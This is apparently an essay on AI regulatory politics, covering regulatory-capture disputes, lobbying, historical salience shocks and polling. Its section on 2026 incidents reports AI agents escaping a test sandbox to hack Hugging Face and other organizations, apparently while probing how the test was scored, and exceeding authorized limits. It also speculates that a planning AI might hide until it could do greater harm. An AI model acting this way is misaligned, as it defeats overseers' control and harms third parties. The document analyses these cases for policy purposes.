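David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, made the best-known accusation of this kind. In a post on October 14, 2025, he accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also held the company "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was damaging start-ups. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, called the attack "perplexing" (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

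A week later, Amodei (2025) replied in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* that SB 53 exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption. He said he preferred a single federal standard but could not wait for Congress. He added that tens of thousands of start-ups were Anthropic's customers, so harming them would make no sense. This last argument does not cover start-ups that might build competing models.

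Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026, after leaving his White House post. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'* (Kahn, 2026) reports his argument that a federal AI agency would make models wait in long queues for approval while China faced no such constraint. Amodei answered that Anthropic tries to design proposals that slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. Kahn concedes that large companies can comply more easily, but observes that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food-safety rules. However, opening a restaurant costs far less than training a frontier model, so frontier AI would have few competitors with or without regulation.

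### Who pays under a threshold

Such exemptions keep most of the start-ups Sacks mentioned outside the frontier laws. A company that builds an application on someone else's model also avoids SB 53's heaviest duties, however much it earns. In the earlier example, with an exemption below $500 million, the small developer would pay nothing and keep its customers, while the large one would lose $50 million instead of gaining $10 million. A company that wanted to raise small rivals' costs would therefore not have proposed this exemption.

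The companies with the best reason to complain are those just above the revenue threshold. If compliance costs $20 million a year, a developer with $500 million in revenue would spend 4 percent of it on compliance. Anthropic, whose revenue had reached an annual rate of $65 billion by August 2026, would spend about 0.03 percent. The FRONTIER Act would require continuous outside assessment only of developers with more than $5 billion in revenue, for which the same cost would be at most 0.4 percent.

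A start-up may also not stay exempt for long. Anthropic's annualized revenue grew from $1 billion to $7 billion in nine months of 2025. A start-up with $100 million in revenue that grew as fast would pass the $500 million threshold in a little over seven months, though by then it could better afford to comply.

Dean Ball, a policy researcher, argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that a computing threshold set at today's frontier will later cover smaller companies, because the frontier keeps moving. If the price of computing halves every two years, the amount that costs $100 million today will cost $25 million in four years. Such thresholds can also miss dangerous models. Ball notes that several would not have covered the first reasoning models, which got much of their ability from additional training after the main run. He would rather regulate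 the largest AI companies as a whole than particular models.

Sacks has a stronger case on open-weight models, commonly called open-source. Their developers often cannot monitor how people use them or stop users from removing the safeguards. Anthropic keeps control of its models and could comply with a rule that required both, but an open-weight rival of any size might be unable to. Anthropic says it has never sought a ban on open models, as Willison (2026) records, but it did not sign a July 2026 industry letter supporting them. Quartz (2026) reports that Amodei instead called for mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models before release, with less capable ones from start-ups and universities exempt. He also wanted a crackdown on large-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on the outputs of a better one. Distillation may well help China avoid American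 limits on chips, as Amodei says, but a crackdown would also protect Anthropic from companies that copy its products. Anthropic's commercial interest and its stated fears both favor the same policy, so its support for that policy alone does not show which matters more to the company.

No single motive fully explains the rest of Anthropic's record. Its support for SB 1047 in 2024 was hesitant. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) quotes a letter in which Amodei wrote that the amended bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs" but that he was not certain. He later told KQED that the bill's precise tests would have been too rigid and would soon have been out of date. A company trying to burden its rivals would have welcomed rigid tests, and one motivated only by fear might have accepted them. Anthropic seems to have wanted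 regulation that it could accept. According to The Decoder, it was the only major AI company openly supporting SB 53 at the time, which would be odd if it wanted only what was good for large developers in general.

### OpenAI, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz

OpenAI's position has changed more than Anthropic's. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, warning Newsom that early-stage companies often could not absorb the cost of compliance. In June 2026 it published *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI*, a plan for federal rules that would build on the state laws. The next month its AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August it asked California to extend SB 53 to require developers to monitor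 models for dangerous behavior during training and testing. On September 9 Lehane called for mandatory national regulation.

Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) connects that call with the incidents and with concern that AI could speed up its own development. This plausibly explains the timing, since OpenAI was already one of the largest developers in 2025 and could have supported SB 53 then if it had only wanted to burden small rivals. But its incentives had also changed. OpenAI said that its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research." Once it had paid for them, a law requiring them of everyone would add little to its own costs and a good deal to its competitors'. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such a law could both create a moat around OpenAI and be necessary.

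The details of the September proposal fit more than one motive. Lehane would apply frontier rules to a "handful of well-resourced laboratories", which would exempt the small companies that a regulatory moat would keep out. He also repeated OpenAI's long-standing call for a single national standard. He endorsed four California bills, but the legislature had already passed them, and only one, on chatbots used by children and teenagers, would directly regulate OpenAI's products. The other three dealt with organizations that assess AI risks, AI auditors and companies that make synthetic DNA. Still, he admitted that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of these bills, and he accepted that development might have to slow or stop.

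Politicians also had to weigh such statements against donations to Leading the Future by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The money was his own, and he reportedly decided that same month not to give more. But for about a year, he was a main funder of the campaign against strict state laws while OpenAI was coming to support several of them.

Meta and Andreessen Horowitz have had both beliefs and financial interests that favor light regulation. Vipra and Korinek write that Meta's chief AI scientist in 2023 thought most safety concerns were overblown. Meta was then giving its Llama models away, and outside researchers used them to find ways around the safeguards of ChatGPT and Claude. Rules that made developers responsible for what others did with a released model would have threatened Meta's strategy of giving models away. Andreessen Horowitz owns stakes in many start-ups, and a revenue threshold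 would exempt nearly all of them. But a venture capital firm earns most of its profit from the few companies that become very large, and those would lose the exemption. Investors do not all agree, however. Nolan (2025) reports in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that Hoffman, the venture capitalist who co-founded LinkedIn, defended Anthropic against Sacks.

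Disagreement within an industry can also lead its members to spend more on politics. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that Leading the Future was a direct response to Anthropic's support for state laws, and that it might not have existed otherwise. If he is right, Anthropic's support for regulation also led to better-funded opposition to it.

### Safety work as a substitute for rules

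Sacks thinks that companies use talk of safety to obtain regulation. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, have the opposite concern, that companies use safety techniques to resist oversight. They examine privacy tools, measures against bias, tests of AI models and alignment methods (ways of making a model behave as people intend). They argue that companies also use these techniques to influence the law. For example, a company that trains a model on synthetic data (artificial records that imitate real ones) may argue that privacy law does not apply because no record describes a real person. A developer that designs its own safety tests may cite the results as a reason for lawmakers not to require others.

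The AI Now Institute, a critic of the large technology companies, describes a similar pattern in 2024: the federal government let industry expertise guide its approach to AI safety, and much of the industry then fought SB 1047. This description fits many companies, but not Anthropic.

A safety technique may work well and still help a company avoid regulation, so using one is not evidence of bad faith. It matters more whether the company will accept penalties for failing to use it. By that standard, OpenAI's request that California require monitoring is more credible than a promise to monitor, if the company keeps supporting the requirement once legislators start to write it.

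### What employees want

A developer's employees have different interests from the company. Many own shares that would lose value if development slowed, but they also bear the risk themselves and know more about it than most people do. On July 28, 2026, a group of them published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The letter had 1,134 signatories on the first day (SiliconANGLE 2026, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*) and later 1,324 (Willison). The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

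The signatories wanted government help because a company that slows down alone may fall behind. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by refusing to cooperate, though both would be better off cooperating. Suppose that two developers each value the outcome at 8 if both slow down and at 4 if both race. If only one races, it gets 10 and the other gets 2. Racing is better for each whatever the other does, so both race and get 4. A fine of 3 for racing makes slowing down the better choice in every case. If its rival slows down, a developer now gets 7 by racing and 8 by slowing down. If its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 2 by slowing down. Both therefore slow down and get 8, and neither pays the fine.

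A developer can therefore gain from a rule that restricts it if the rule also restricts its rivals. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) reaches a related result in a model where one company creates a general-purpose AI system and another adapts it for a particular use. Suitable safety standards for both companies work as a commitment and can improve safety and performance. Weak standards for the second company alone can make the system less safe, perhaps because the creator leaves the safety work to that company. According to Vipra and Korinek, Google and Microsoft asked European officials for a similar arrangement, in which the rules would cover companies that use general-purpose models rather than those that make them.

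An agreement to slow down could also be a cartel, since developers that released models less often would spend less on competing and might charge more. Vipra and Korinek therefore suggest that competition authorities specify which safety agreements they will allow. Government involvement could make such an agreement legal, but officials would still have to check that it reduced risk and did not just raise profits.

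The letter is limited evidence of employee pressure on AI companies. Anthropic's employees risked little by signing something that their chief executive had also signed. OpenAI endorsed it as a company, but only on the ground that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future", as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. Nobody had to slow down immediately. Employees have more power when they object to something specific that their company is doing, as OpenAI employees did over Brockman's donations.

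### Organized interests that AI threatens

Like AI companies, professions and media companies have a great deal at stake in AI regulation, and they include some of the most powerful interest groups in American politics. Ball expects them to ask a central AI regulator for protection. They might ask it to require that a licensed professional review any AI output that competes with a professional's work, and Ball cites a Nevada bill as an example. The public would then pay more for services that AI could have made cheap.

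Olson's theory supports this objection just as it supports the argument about developers. Suppose that each year AI could save 50 million people $40 each on legal paperwork, or $2 billion in all, and would cost 100,000 lawyers $15,000 each, or $1.5 billion. Society would be $500 million better off. But few people will campaign to save $40, while lawyers live in every legislator's district and already have associations, which in many states they must join to practice. Political pressure could therefore make the regulation of useful AI too strict.

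Unlike people exposed to a catastrophic risk, the people who would save $40 have a rich industry on their side, because developers want to sell them the service. The lawyers would therefore face organized opposition, which makes the result harder to predict than Ball's argument suggests.

Not all the rules that professions ask for are protectionist. Vipra and Korinek think that AI and human services should face the same standards on matters such as discrimination and financial advice, even if this reduces the use of AI in some fields. A rule that human advisers and AI systems must both give suitable advice protects customers, but advisers are the main beneficiaries of a rule that a human must approve the system's advice no matter how accurate it becomes.

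Most of this pressure has little to do with catastrophic risk. A law firm gains nothing when a developer has to test whether its model could help someone build a biological weapon, and a newspaper that wants payment for its articles gains nothing from better security around the model trained on them. Legislators can therefore regulate professional uses of AI too heavily and catastrophic risk too lightly at the same time. Ball's objection limits the original prediction to particular kinds of rules but does not refute it.

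Professions threatened by AI could still help safety advocates when a measure would slow all of AI. A national pause on building data centers, which some politicians have proposed, would protect many jobs and delay more dangerous models. Illustrators and call-center workers might then be better bootleggers than any developer. But the pause would also hold back useful AI, and these workers might lose interest in a narrower bill that dealt only with catastrophic risk.

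Their demands can also make safety laws harder to defend. Each state rule that protects a profession gives companies another reason to seek federal preemption, and a broad preemption clause could override state frontier safety laws as well. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors avoided part of this problem by leaving most rules on AI use to the states.

Ball would reduce the danger of a captured regulator by letting several private bodies compete to oversee developers under government supervision. Developers that volunteered for this oversight would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. But developers might choose the most lenient overseer, which Ball recognizes and tries to prevent, and the legal protection would leave victims of misuse to bear more of the harm themselves. A simpler precaution is to give a public regulator authority only over catastrophic risk, so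 it could not grant what the lawyers and newspapers want.

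## How sudden public attention changes the outcome

Disagreement among companies can help a safety rule even when voters ignore it. Public attention can help more, because it changes what a politician loses by siding with an industry. In the earlier model of lobbying, quadrupling a, the government's weight on general welfare, raised a rule from 50 percent to 80 percent of its best strictness. In political science, salience is how much attention voters pay to an issue when they judge politicians, and a salience shock is an event that suddenly raises it. After such an event, people who never joined a group or gave it money can still pressure a politician with their votes. But they may lose interest within months, while the companies keep lobbying.

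### From an event to a law

In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper studied the rules on corporate takeovers in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. Managers usually got the rules they wanted, whichever party governed, because few voters cared about takeovers. Managers had skilled lobbyists, and their expertise won them deference from politicians and journalists. Both advantages shrink when the public starts paying attention to an issue, because journalists look for other experts and politicians who defer to managers may lose votes. Executive pay, which angered voters, gave managers more trouble than takeovers did.

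The change from quiet to noisy politics starts when an accident shows people a danger they had ignored. Newspapers keep reporting on it because their readers care. Challengers then ask why a senator blocked last year's safety bill, and a favor to the industry that used to do him no harm begins to lose him votes. He wants to vote for something quickly, so he needs a bill that someone has already drafted. If there isn't one, a committee has to write it, and by the time it finishes he may no longer be at risk of losing his seat.

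John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), based on 247 interviews about American health and transport policy, explains why proposals tend to be drafted before an issue gets public attention. Specialists work on them for years, whether or not anyone is asking for them. When a problem becomes urgent or an election changes who governs, advocates have a short opportunity, called a policy window, to present an old proposal as the answer to the new problem.

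Thomas Birkland defined a focusing event as one that is sudden, rare and harmful, and that the public and policymakers learn of at about the same time. In *After Disaster* (1997), he compared how Congress responded to different kinds of disaster. After earthquakes, it discussed prevention, because seismologists and engineers had organized to ask for it. Hurricanes also did enormous damage, but no comparable group pushed for prevention, and Congress mostly discussed relief. A shock therefore only partly substitutes for organization, because an organized group still has to tell politicians what to do with the attention.

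Anthony Downs's 1972 essay *Up and Down with Ecology* describes how public attention fades. After an alarmed and enthusiastic start, people discover what a remedy would cost and that they would bear some of the cost. Some become discouraged or bored, and another issue takes over. GZERO Media's *Terrorism fades as Americans' top concern* (2026) reports that 46 percent of Americans named terrorism as their top concern in a Gallup poll a month after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and less than 1 percent did in August 2026. Downs also expected that the agencies and programs governments set up during a burst of attention would often outlast it, and the Department of Homeland Security, which Congress created in 2002, still exists.

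In the lobbying model, having a bill ready when an accident happens leads to a stricter rule. Suppose the industry is united, the public is unorganized, and an accident raises a from 1 to 4, with half of the remaining increase disappearing every four months. A bill that passes after four months will be 71 percent as strict as the best rule, and one that passes after a year will be 58 percent as strict, compared with 50 percent if there had been no accident. If an agency can later loosen the rule by itself, the rule will drift back toward 50 percent as attention fades. If only Congress can loosen it, the veto points that used to block the rule will protect it.

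### Thalidomide and the drug law of 1962

Senator Estes Kefauver, a Tennessee Democrat, began hearings on the drug industry in December 1959, mainly because he thought medicines cost too much. His 1961 bill would have made companies prove to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that their drugs worked and license their patents to competitors after three years. Existing law required evidence only that a drug was safe, and a company could sell it if the FDA did not object within a fixed period. In June 1962, administration officials and Senate staff met industry lawyers without Kefauver and agreed on a much weaker bill.

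On July 15, the *Washington Post* reported that Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, had kept the sedative thalidomide off the American market by repeatedly asking its manufacturer for better evidence of safety. Women in other countries had taken it for morning sickness, and about 10,000 children had been born with severe defects, many without arms or legs. Kefauver's staff had brought the story to the newspaper. The Senate passed a strengthened bill on August 23 by 78 to 0. President Kennedy signed the law on October 10, 87 days after the article and less than four weeks before the midterm elections.

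The new law required companies to show through controlled trials that a drug was effective, and to get FDA approval before selling it. Companies also had to report side effects, and researchers generally had to obtain patients' consent. The law left out the patent clause, which was closest to Kefauver's original purpose.

The requirement to prove effectiveness also had little to do with the disaster. Thalidomide worked well as a sedative, and Kelsey had been able to stop it under the old law. Congress passed the parts of Kefauver's bill that an alarmed public could support, whether or not they would have prevented the disaster.

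### The financial crisis and the Dodd-Frank Act

The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on September 15, 2008, and President Obama signed the Dodd-Frank Act, the main American response to the financial crisis, on July 21, 2010. Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor, had already proposed one important part of the act, a consumer agency for financial products, in 2007. Much of the rest had to be worked out after the crisis, and Congress left a great deal of it to regulators, who had to write almost 400 rules. Three years later they had finished fewer than half. They did this work in meetings and comment letters that few voters followed, and Culpepper would expect banks to do best under those conditions.

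Congress then began to roll back parts of the act. In December 2014 it repealed most of a section that would have moved some risky trading out of federally insured banks. It put the repeal in a spending bill that the government needed to stay open. The *New York Times* had reported that Citigroup's lobbyists wrote most of an earlier version of the repeal. In 2018 members of both parties voted for a law that raised the asset threshold for automatic stricter supervision of banks from $50 billion to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, whose chief executive had asked Congress for a higher threshold, had about $210 billion in assets when it failed in March 2023. In its own review, the Federal Reserve blamed the bank's managers and supervisors, but also the looser rules. In 2025 the Trump administration told the consumer agency to stop most of its work.

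Parts of Dodd-Frank remain in force. The largest banks, for example, still face stress tests, which check whether they could survive a severe recession. But Dodd-Frank lost important provisions within eight years, whereas the drug law kept its central requirement for more than 60.

### Why the drug law lasted longer

Under the drug law, a company cannot sell a drug until the FDA has approved it, so delays at a slow or underfunded agency cost the company money. Under much of Dodd-Frank, by contrast, banks could carry on as before until a regulator finished writing a rule, so they benefited from every month of delay.

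The drug law also gave some people a reason to defend it. Medical researchers ran the trials it required, and Peltzman observed that large companies could afford those trials more easily than their small competitors. The size threshold in Dodd-Frank had no such defenders. Mid-sized banks wanted it higher, the largest banks had little reason to object, and most voters had never heard of it. The threshold was also a single number, so changing it looked like a technical adjustment.

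Comparing the two laws is useful for judging AI bills, although two laws cannot establish a general rule and drugs differ from banks in many ways. The FRONTIER Act would let a developer release a model unless the Secretary of Commerce suspended it, so a hesitant official would help the developer. The act would also leave the minimum requirements for safety frameworks to a new official, who might write them after voters had lost interest. Its outside assessments look more durable, because the firms that sell them would lobby to keep them.

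### The 2026 incidents

Between July 11 and 13, 2026, attackers broke into Hugging Face. The company disclosed the attack on July 16, and four days later OpenAI found that its own AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, were probably responsible. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had taken part. METR believed they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

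Other disclosures followed. On July 30 Anthropic said that its models had broken into three organizations during badly configured tests since April, and in September it disclosed a fourth case. Later that month the Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had also probed US government websites.

The breach only partly fits Birkland's definition. It was sudden and unusual, but the public learned about it in pieces over about ten weeks, and it had no victims newspapers could photograph. Someone who read only the headlines could take it for another case of hackers breaking into a technology company.

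Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act that same month, so Congress had a proposal to consider, but the bill had not moved out of committee by September. The coming election cannot fully explain the delay, because Congress passed the drug law just before the 1962 midterm. By then, however, the public had seen pictures of injured children, and the president supported the bill. In 2026 the president opposed binding rules.

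### Which responses bind anyone?

The companies responded first. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training for two weeks, and it held its largest planned training run until August 28. Anthropic stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training for several weeks. In late September, after another agent got around its restrictions, OpenAI announced a much broader pause for its most capable models and shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests. These decisions must have been expensive, but each company set its own terms and was free to start again. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the first model it classed as having critical hacking capabilities, on September 3, less than two months after the breach.

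An official confirmed to Reuters on September 30 that the Federal Trade Commission is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach, so that disclosure cannot have prompted it. The commission can demand documents and sue companies for unfair or deceptive practices. A settlement could bind the company that signed it, but an inquiry alone sets no safety standard.

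Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an investigation of the breach in September. Democrats promised more investigations after winning both chambers, and Senator Ed Markey joked about how many subpoenas there would be. According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats and outside groups want to examine AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents, among other subjects. A subpoena compels a witness to answer questions or hand over documents, but it doesn't require anyone to make a model safer. Investigations can still matter a great deal if they find something alarming, as Kefauver's staff did.

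Some state rules were already binding. California's SB 53 requires developers to report serious incidents, but much of its definition of such incidents depends on death, injury or catastrophic harm. The July breach injured nobody, so it is unclear whether the law required a report. The White House accord, signed in September, is voluntary.

Congress seems to be preparing for another incident. In November, members of both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which has more than two dozen House members. When an AI system malfunctions or is compromised, the caucus plans to determine the causes and advise Congress. The Leadership Now Project, a business group, published a plan for mandatory incident reporting, powers to stop the deployment of catastrophically risky models, and liability rules. A caucus cannot compel companies to do anything, but it is the kind of organized group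 that was missing for hurricanes in Birkland's comparison.

Committees may also compete for control of the issue. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become House speaker in January, had left open the possibility of a special panel on AI. According to Lau and colleagues, some incoming committee leaders lobbied against it to protect their own powers.

### How attention moved to chips

A different AI story did lead to binding rules. On October 29, the *New York Times* reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had a close relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom American intelligence officials considered a Chinese intelligence asset. Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer, had already been accused of helping restricted chips reach China. On November 16, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in data centers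 abroad. A week later, it added Megaspeed and six other companies to its list of restricted firms.

The Commerce Department may have been working on the rule before the story appeared, so the scandal may only have hurried it. Even so, the sequence resembles Kingdon's account. Several bills on chip exports already existed, and their supporters tried to add them to the annual defense bill as soon as the scandal broke. House leaders of both parties backed the idea, acting on a fear of China that the parties already shared. The department could issue its rule without a vote in Congress.

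None of this made a model safer to release in the United States, and it took up time that lawmakers might have spent on the July breach. The Senate Banking Committee scheduled a hearing with Huang for December 3, and Democrats promised to investigate both Nvidia and the administration. Public attention to AI can produce strict rules quickly while doing almost nothing to reduce catastrophic risk.

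### Worry about AI and votes about AI

Polls show that most Americans worry about AI but very few put it first. In Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026) and Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), voters chose the most important issues from a list. In the AP-NORC poll described in National Herald's *US midterm voters want Congress to tackle costs, Iran war*, they could rate as many goals as they liked a high priority. The other two polls in the table, which measure worry, come from Pew Research Center's *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public's Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (2026) and Bull's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026), which reports another AP-NORC survey.

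| Source | Dates and sample (2026) | Question | AI | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigator Research | May 5–14; 1,500 likely voters in competitive districts | "most important issue that Congress should make a top priority" | 1% | Government corruption: 15% |
| Echelon Insights | June; voters | First or second most important issue | 4% | Cost of living: 46% |
| National Herald | Before the November election; registered voters | High priority for the next Congress | About 40% (new laws regulating AI) | Lower living costs: about 80% |
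| Pew Research Center | September 28–October 4; 5,062 adults | "Very concerned" | 50% (AI's role in the economy) | Gas and energy prices: 74% |
| Bull | Published October 8; Americans | AI is developing "too fast" | 64% | |

The first two polls came before the breach and the others after it, but their questions differed, so the higher percentages do not show that the breach made AI more salient. Polls in which people pick only one issue also miss issues that many of them care about somewhat. UA.News' *War with Iran ranks among key US midterm issues* mentions a September Emerson poll in which AI regulation ranked just behind immigration and gasoline prices. It also mentions a Pew survey in which voters answered in their own words. Government ethics came second in that survey with only 9 percent, so at most 9 percent can have named AI.

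The economy, healthcare and the war in Iran, rather than AI, led voters' priorities in Gallup's last survey before the election, according to Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*. Gallup interviewed 1,057 registered voters from October 1 to 19, and 50 percent of them called the economy extremely important to their vote, according to UA.News' *Gallup names top US voter concerns ahead of midterm elections*.

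The November exit poll did not measure how many voters put AI first. NBC News and other news organizations conducted the poll, which asked voters to choose the most important problem facing the country from six answers that did not include AI. Adevărul's *Doi din trei americani dezaprobă activitatea lui Trump* (2026) reports that 39 percent chose the economy and 33 percent the state of democracy. The other choices were immigration, healthcare, foreign policy and crime. The sample was large. NBC expected more than 75,000 interviews at polling places, by phone and online, according to The Blaze's *Early exit polling shows very unhappy voters* (2026), and the tables in ABC News' *Voter Polls for 2026 US House Election* (2026) include almost 80,000 respondents.

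The poll did ask about AI separately. NDTV Profit reports that two-thirds of voters said AI would harm society more than it would help. Lau and colleagues report that more than half said AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice of candidates, which they see as an apparent mandate to address AI policy. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports a very similar result but refers only to "AI data centers", which it describes as a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most crucial issue.

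The difference in wording matters because someone can oppose a data center without having thought about a model escaping human control. CBS's earlier polling found that people were skeptical mainly because of the effects on the environment and local resources. These voters can give legislators a mandate on electricity and land use. Some may also want safety tests, but legislators cannot learn how many from a question about data centers.

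### Other harms from AI

Poll questions about jobs and privacy have the same limitation. In an April Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters, 63 percent thought AI hurt people's privacy and 56 percent thought it hurt job creation (*Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*). Saad (2026) reports in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* that 27 percent of workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier. A government could respond to these fears with retraining or a privacy law and do nothing about catastrophic risk.

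Newly elected politicians also interpret the public's fear differently. Ben McAdams warned after his victory that AI could "destroy our kids." Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina promised to regulate chatbots and set federal technical standards for generative AI. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia said that technology billionaires were building bunkers while warning of human extinction. Only Ossoff spoke directly about catastrophic risk, but a law on any of these subjects would let a politician claim to have acted on AI.

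AI safety campaigners cite a figure that suggests concern about catastrophe has fallen. They say the Seismic Foundation, which surveyed more than 10,000 people in five countries, found that concern about loss of control dropped from 67 percent to 36 percent in two years. The claim usually circulates without the question wording or details of the earlier sample. If the two surveys used different questions or covered different countries, much of the drop could come from those differences rather than a change in opinion, so the reported fall is best treated as unconfirmed. The American polls above do not contradict it, because none of them included a question about loss of control.

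Public worry about AI also has little effect on politicians if voters cannot connect it to a party. In July, 51 percent of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy, according to Pew Research Center (2026). Newsmax's *Poll* (2026) reports that in an NBC poll of 1,000 registered voters in late February and early March, 33 percent said neither party was doing a good job on AI and 24 percent said the parties were about the same. Advertising can still win over such voters.

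Party loyalty is a further obstacle. Most Republicans in the CBS exit poll opposed a new data center near them, but most of them still voted for Republican candidates. Loyal voters like these make f small in Grossman and Helpman's model.

### Would a warning shot change policy?

In AI safety writing, a warning shot is a smaller incident that reveals a larger danger. Writers disagreed about the likely effects of warning shots long before 2026. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about catastrophic AI risk, doubted in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that any event would settle whether the danger was close. He described an experiment in which people in a room filling with smoke often stayed if the others seemed calm. A fire alarm helps because it makes leaving socially acceptable, even for someone who has already seen the smoke. He expected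 no comparable signal for AI, because respectable people would always be able to say the danger was still far away.

In *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (2023), Matthew Barnett expected governments to respond much more strongly as AI became more powerful and its dangers more visible, because people would demand regulation, as they have for many other technologies. On this view, present neglect is weak evidence of future neglect, since nobody has yet had much reason to act.

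In 2024 Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organization Redwood Research, asked whether a developer that caught its own AI trying to escape would stop using it. He wasn't sure, because some of its staff would call the behavior a fluke, competitors would keep going, and a shutdown would be very expensive. The summer of 2026 was a partial test. OpenAI paused training and shelved a release, which is more than a complete pessimist would have predicted, but it also released a more capable model within two months. An optimist could take METR's finding about the agents' interest in the scoring system as evidence of a badly designed test, while a pessimist could see hundreds of agents attacking a real company to get information.

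Pessimists often cite the coronavirus pandemic, which killed millions of people but, in their view, led governments to do little to prevent the next one. The comparison is partly fair, but the pandemic divided Americans over masks and vaccines, and many wanted to forget it. Thalidomide is the better precedent for optimists, because a small number of clear cases was enough to change the law when a senator already had a bill. Warning shots sometimes change the law, and they are much more likely to when someone has prepared for them.

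The first large accident may also come too late. Suppose a strict law passes only after an accident kills at least 1,000 people. If accidents become ten times rarer each time the death toll rises tenfold, one in a thousand accidents that kill at least 1,000 people would kill at least a million. If they become only twice as rare, it would be one in eight. Nobody knows which rate is closer to the truth for AI, because there have been too few accidents to estimate it. An AI system that could plan ahead might also avoid causing a visible accident until it could cause a much larger one, so there might be no warning.

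A law passed in haste can also do unexpected harm. In 1973 Peltzman estimated that the 1962 drug law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half without making those that reached patients noticeably more effective. His critics replied that the number had begun to fall before the law passed. But even if his estimate was too high, Congress had passed the law in three months, in response to a drug that the old rules had kept off the market, and with little idea of how the new rules would affect drug development.

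A hurried response to the July breach could make the same kind of mistake. Congress might require better isolation of hacking tests, which would help prevent a repetition but would do nothing about a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. The requirement might also discourage the tests themselves, and developers would then know less about what their models can do. OpenAI and Anthropic faced a Senate investigation and months of bad publicity after disclosing their incidents. Unless reporting is mandatory for everyone, a company that finds the next incident before outsiders do will have a reason to keep quiet, and the public may never learn of it.

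## How advocacy groups represent a diffuse interest

An AI accident is more likely to change the law if somebody already has a bill and the staff to promote it. Olson's theory predicts that the public will rarely pay for such staff. Yet several organizations now lobby full-time for rules to reduce catastrophic AI risk, mostly because a few wealthy donors fund them.

### Patrons

Jack Walker was one of the first political scientists to measure how such groups start. In *The Origins and Maintenance of Interest Groups in America* (1983), he analyzed survey responses from 564 national associations, separating occupational groups from citizen groups, which anyone could join. Among citizen groups, 89 percent had received outside money to start up, compared with 34 percent of business and professional groups in the profit-making sector. Walker called the sources of this money patrons. They included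 wealthy individuals, foundations, government agencies and other associations.

Even a cause with many willing members needs a patron to pay for finding them. Suppose one American in 10,000 would give $100 a year to an AI safety group out of conviction. Those 33,000 members would provide $3.3 million a year, enough to run a small lobbying organization. But the group doesn't know who they are, and if it costs one cent per person to reach all 330 million Americans with an appeal, the search will use up the whole first year's dues.

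Patrons usually kept funding groups after helping to start them. In 1980, citizen groups got 36 percent of their revenue from dues and 43 percent from outside gifts and grants, while profit-sector groups got 77 percent from dues and only 3 percent from outside. Individual patrons took more risks than institutions. Of the groups that individuals supported, 42 percent had received start-up money only from individuals. Of the groups that government agencies supported, 13 percent had received start-up money only from government agencies.

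Walker surveyed only groups that still existed, so his figures can't show how many others survived for a while without a patron. But he does describe how Students for a Democratic Society, a radical student organization, lost its patron. It had more than 20,000 dues-paying members in 1966, but its main income was grants from the United Auto Workers. When the union stopped paying, the group's staff and central organization collapsed almost immediately.

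### Founders, members and allies

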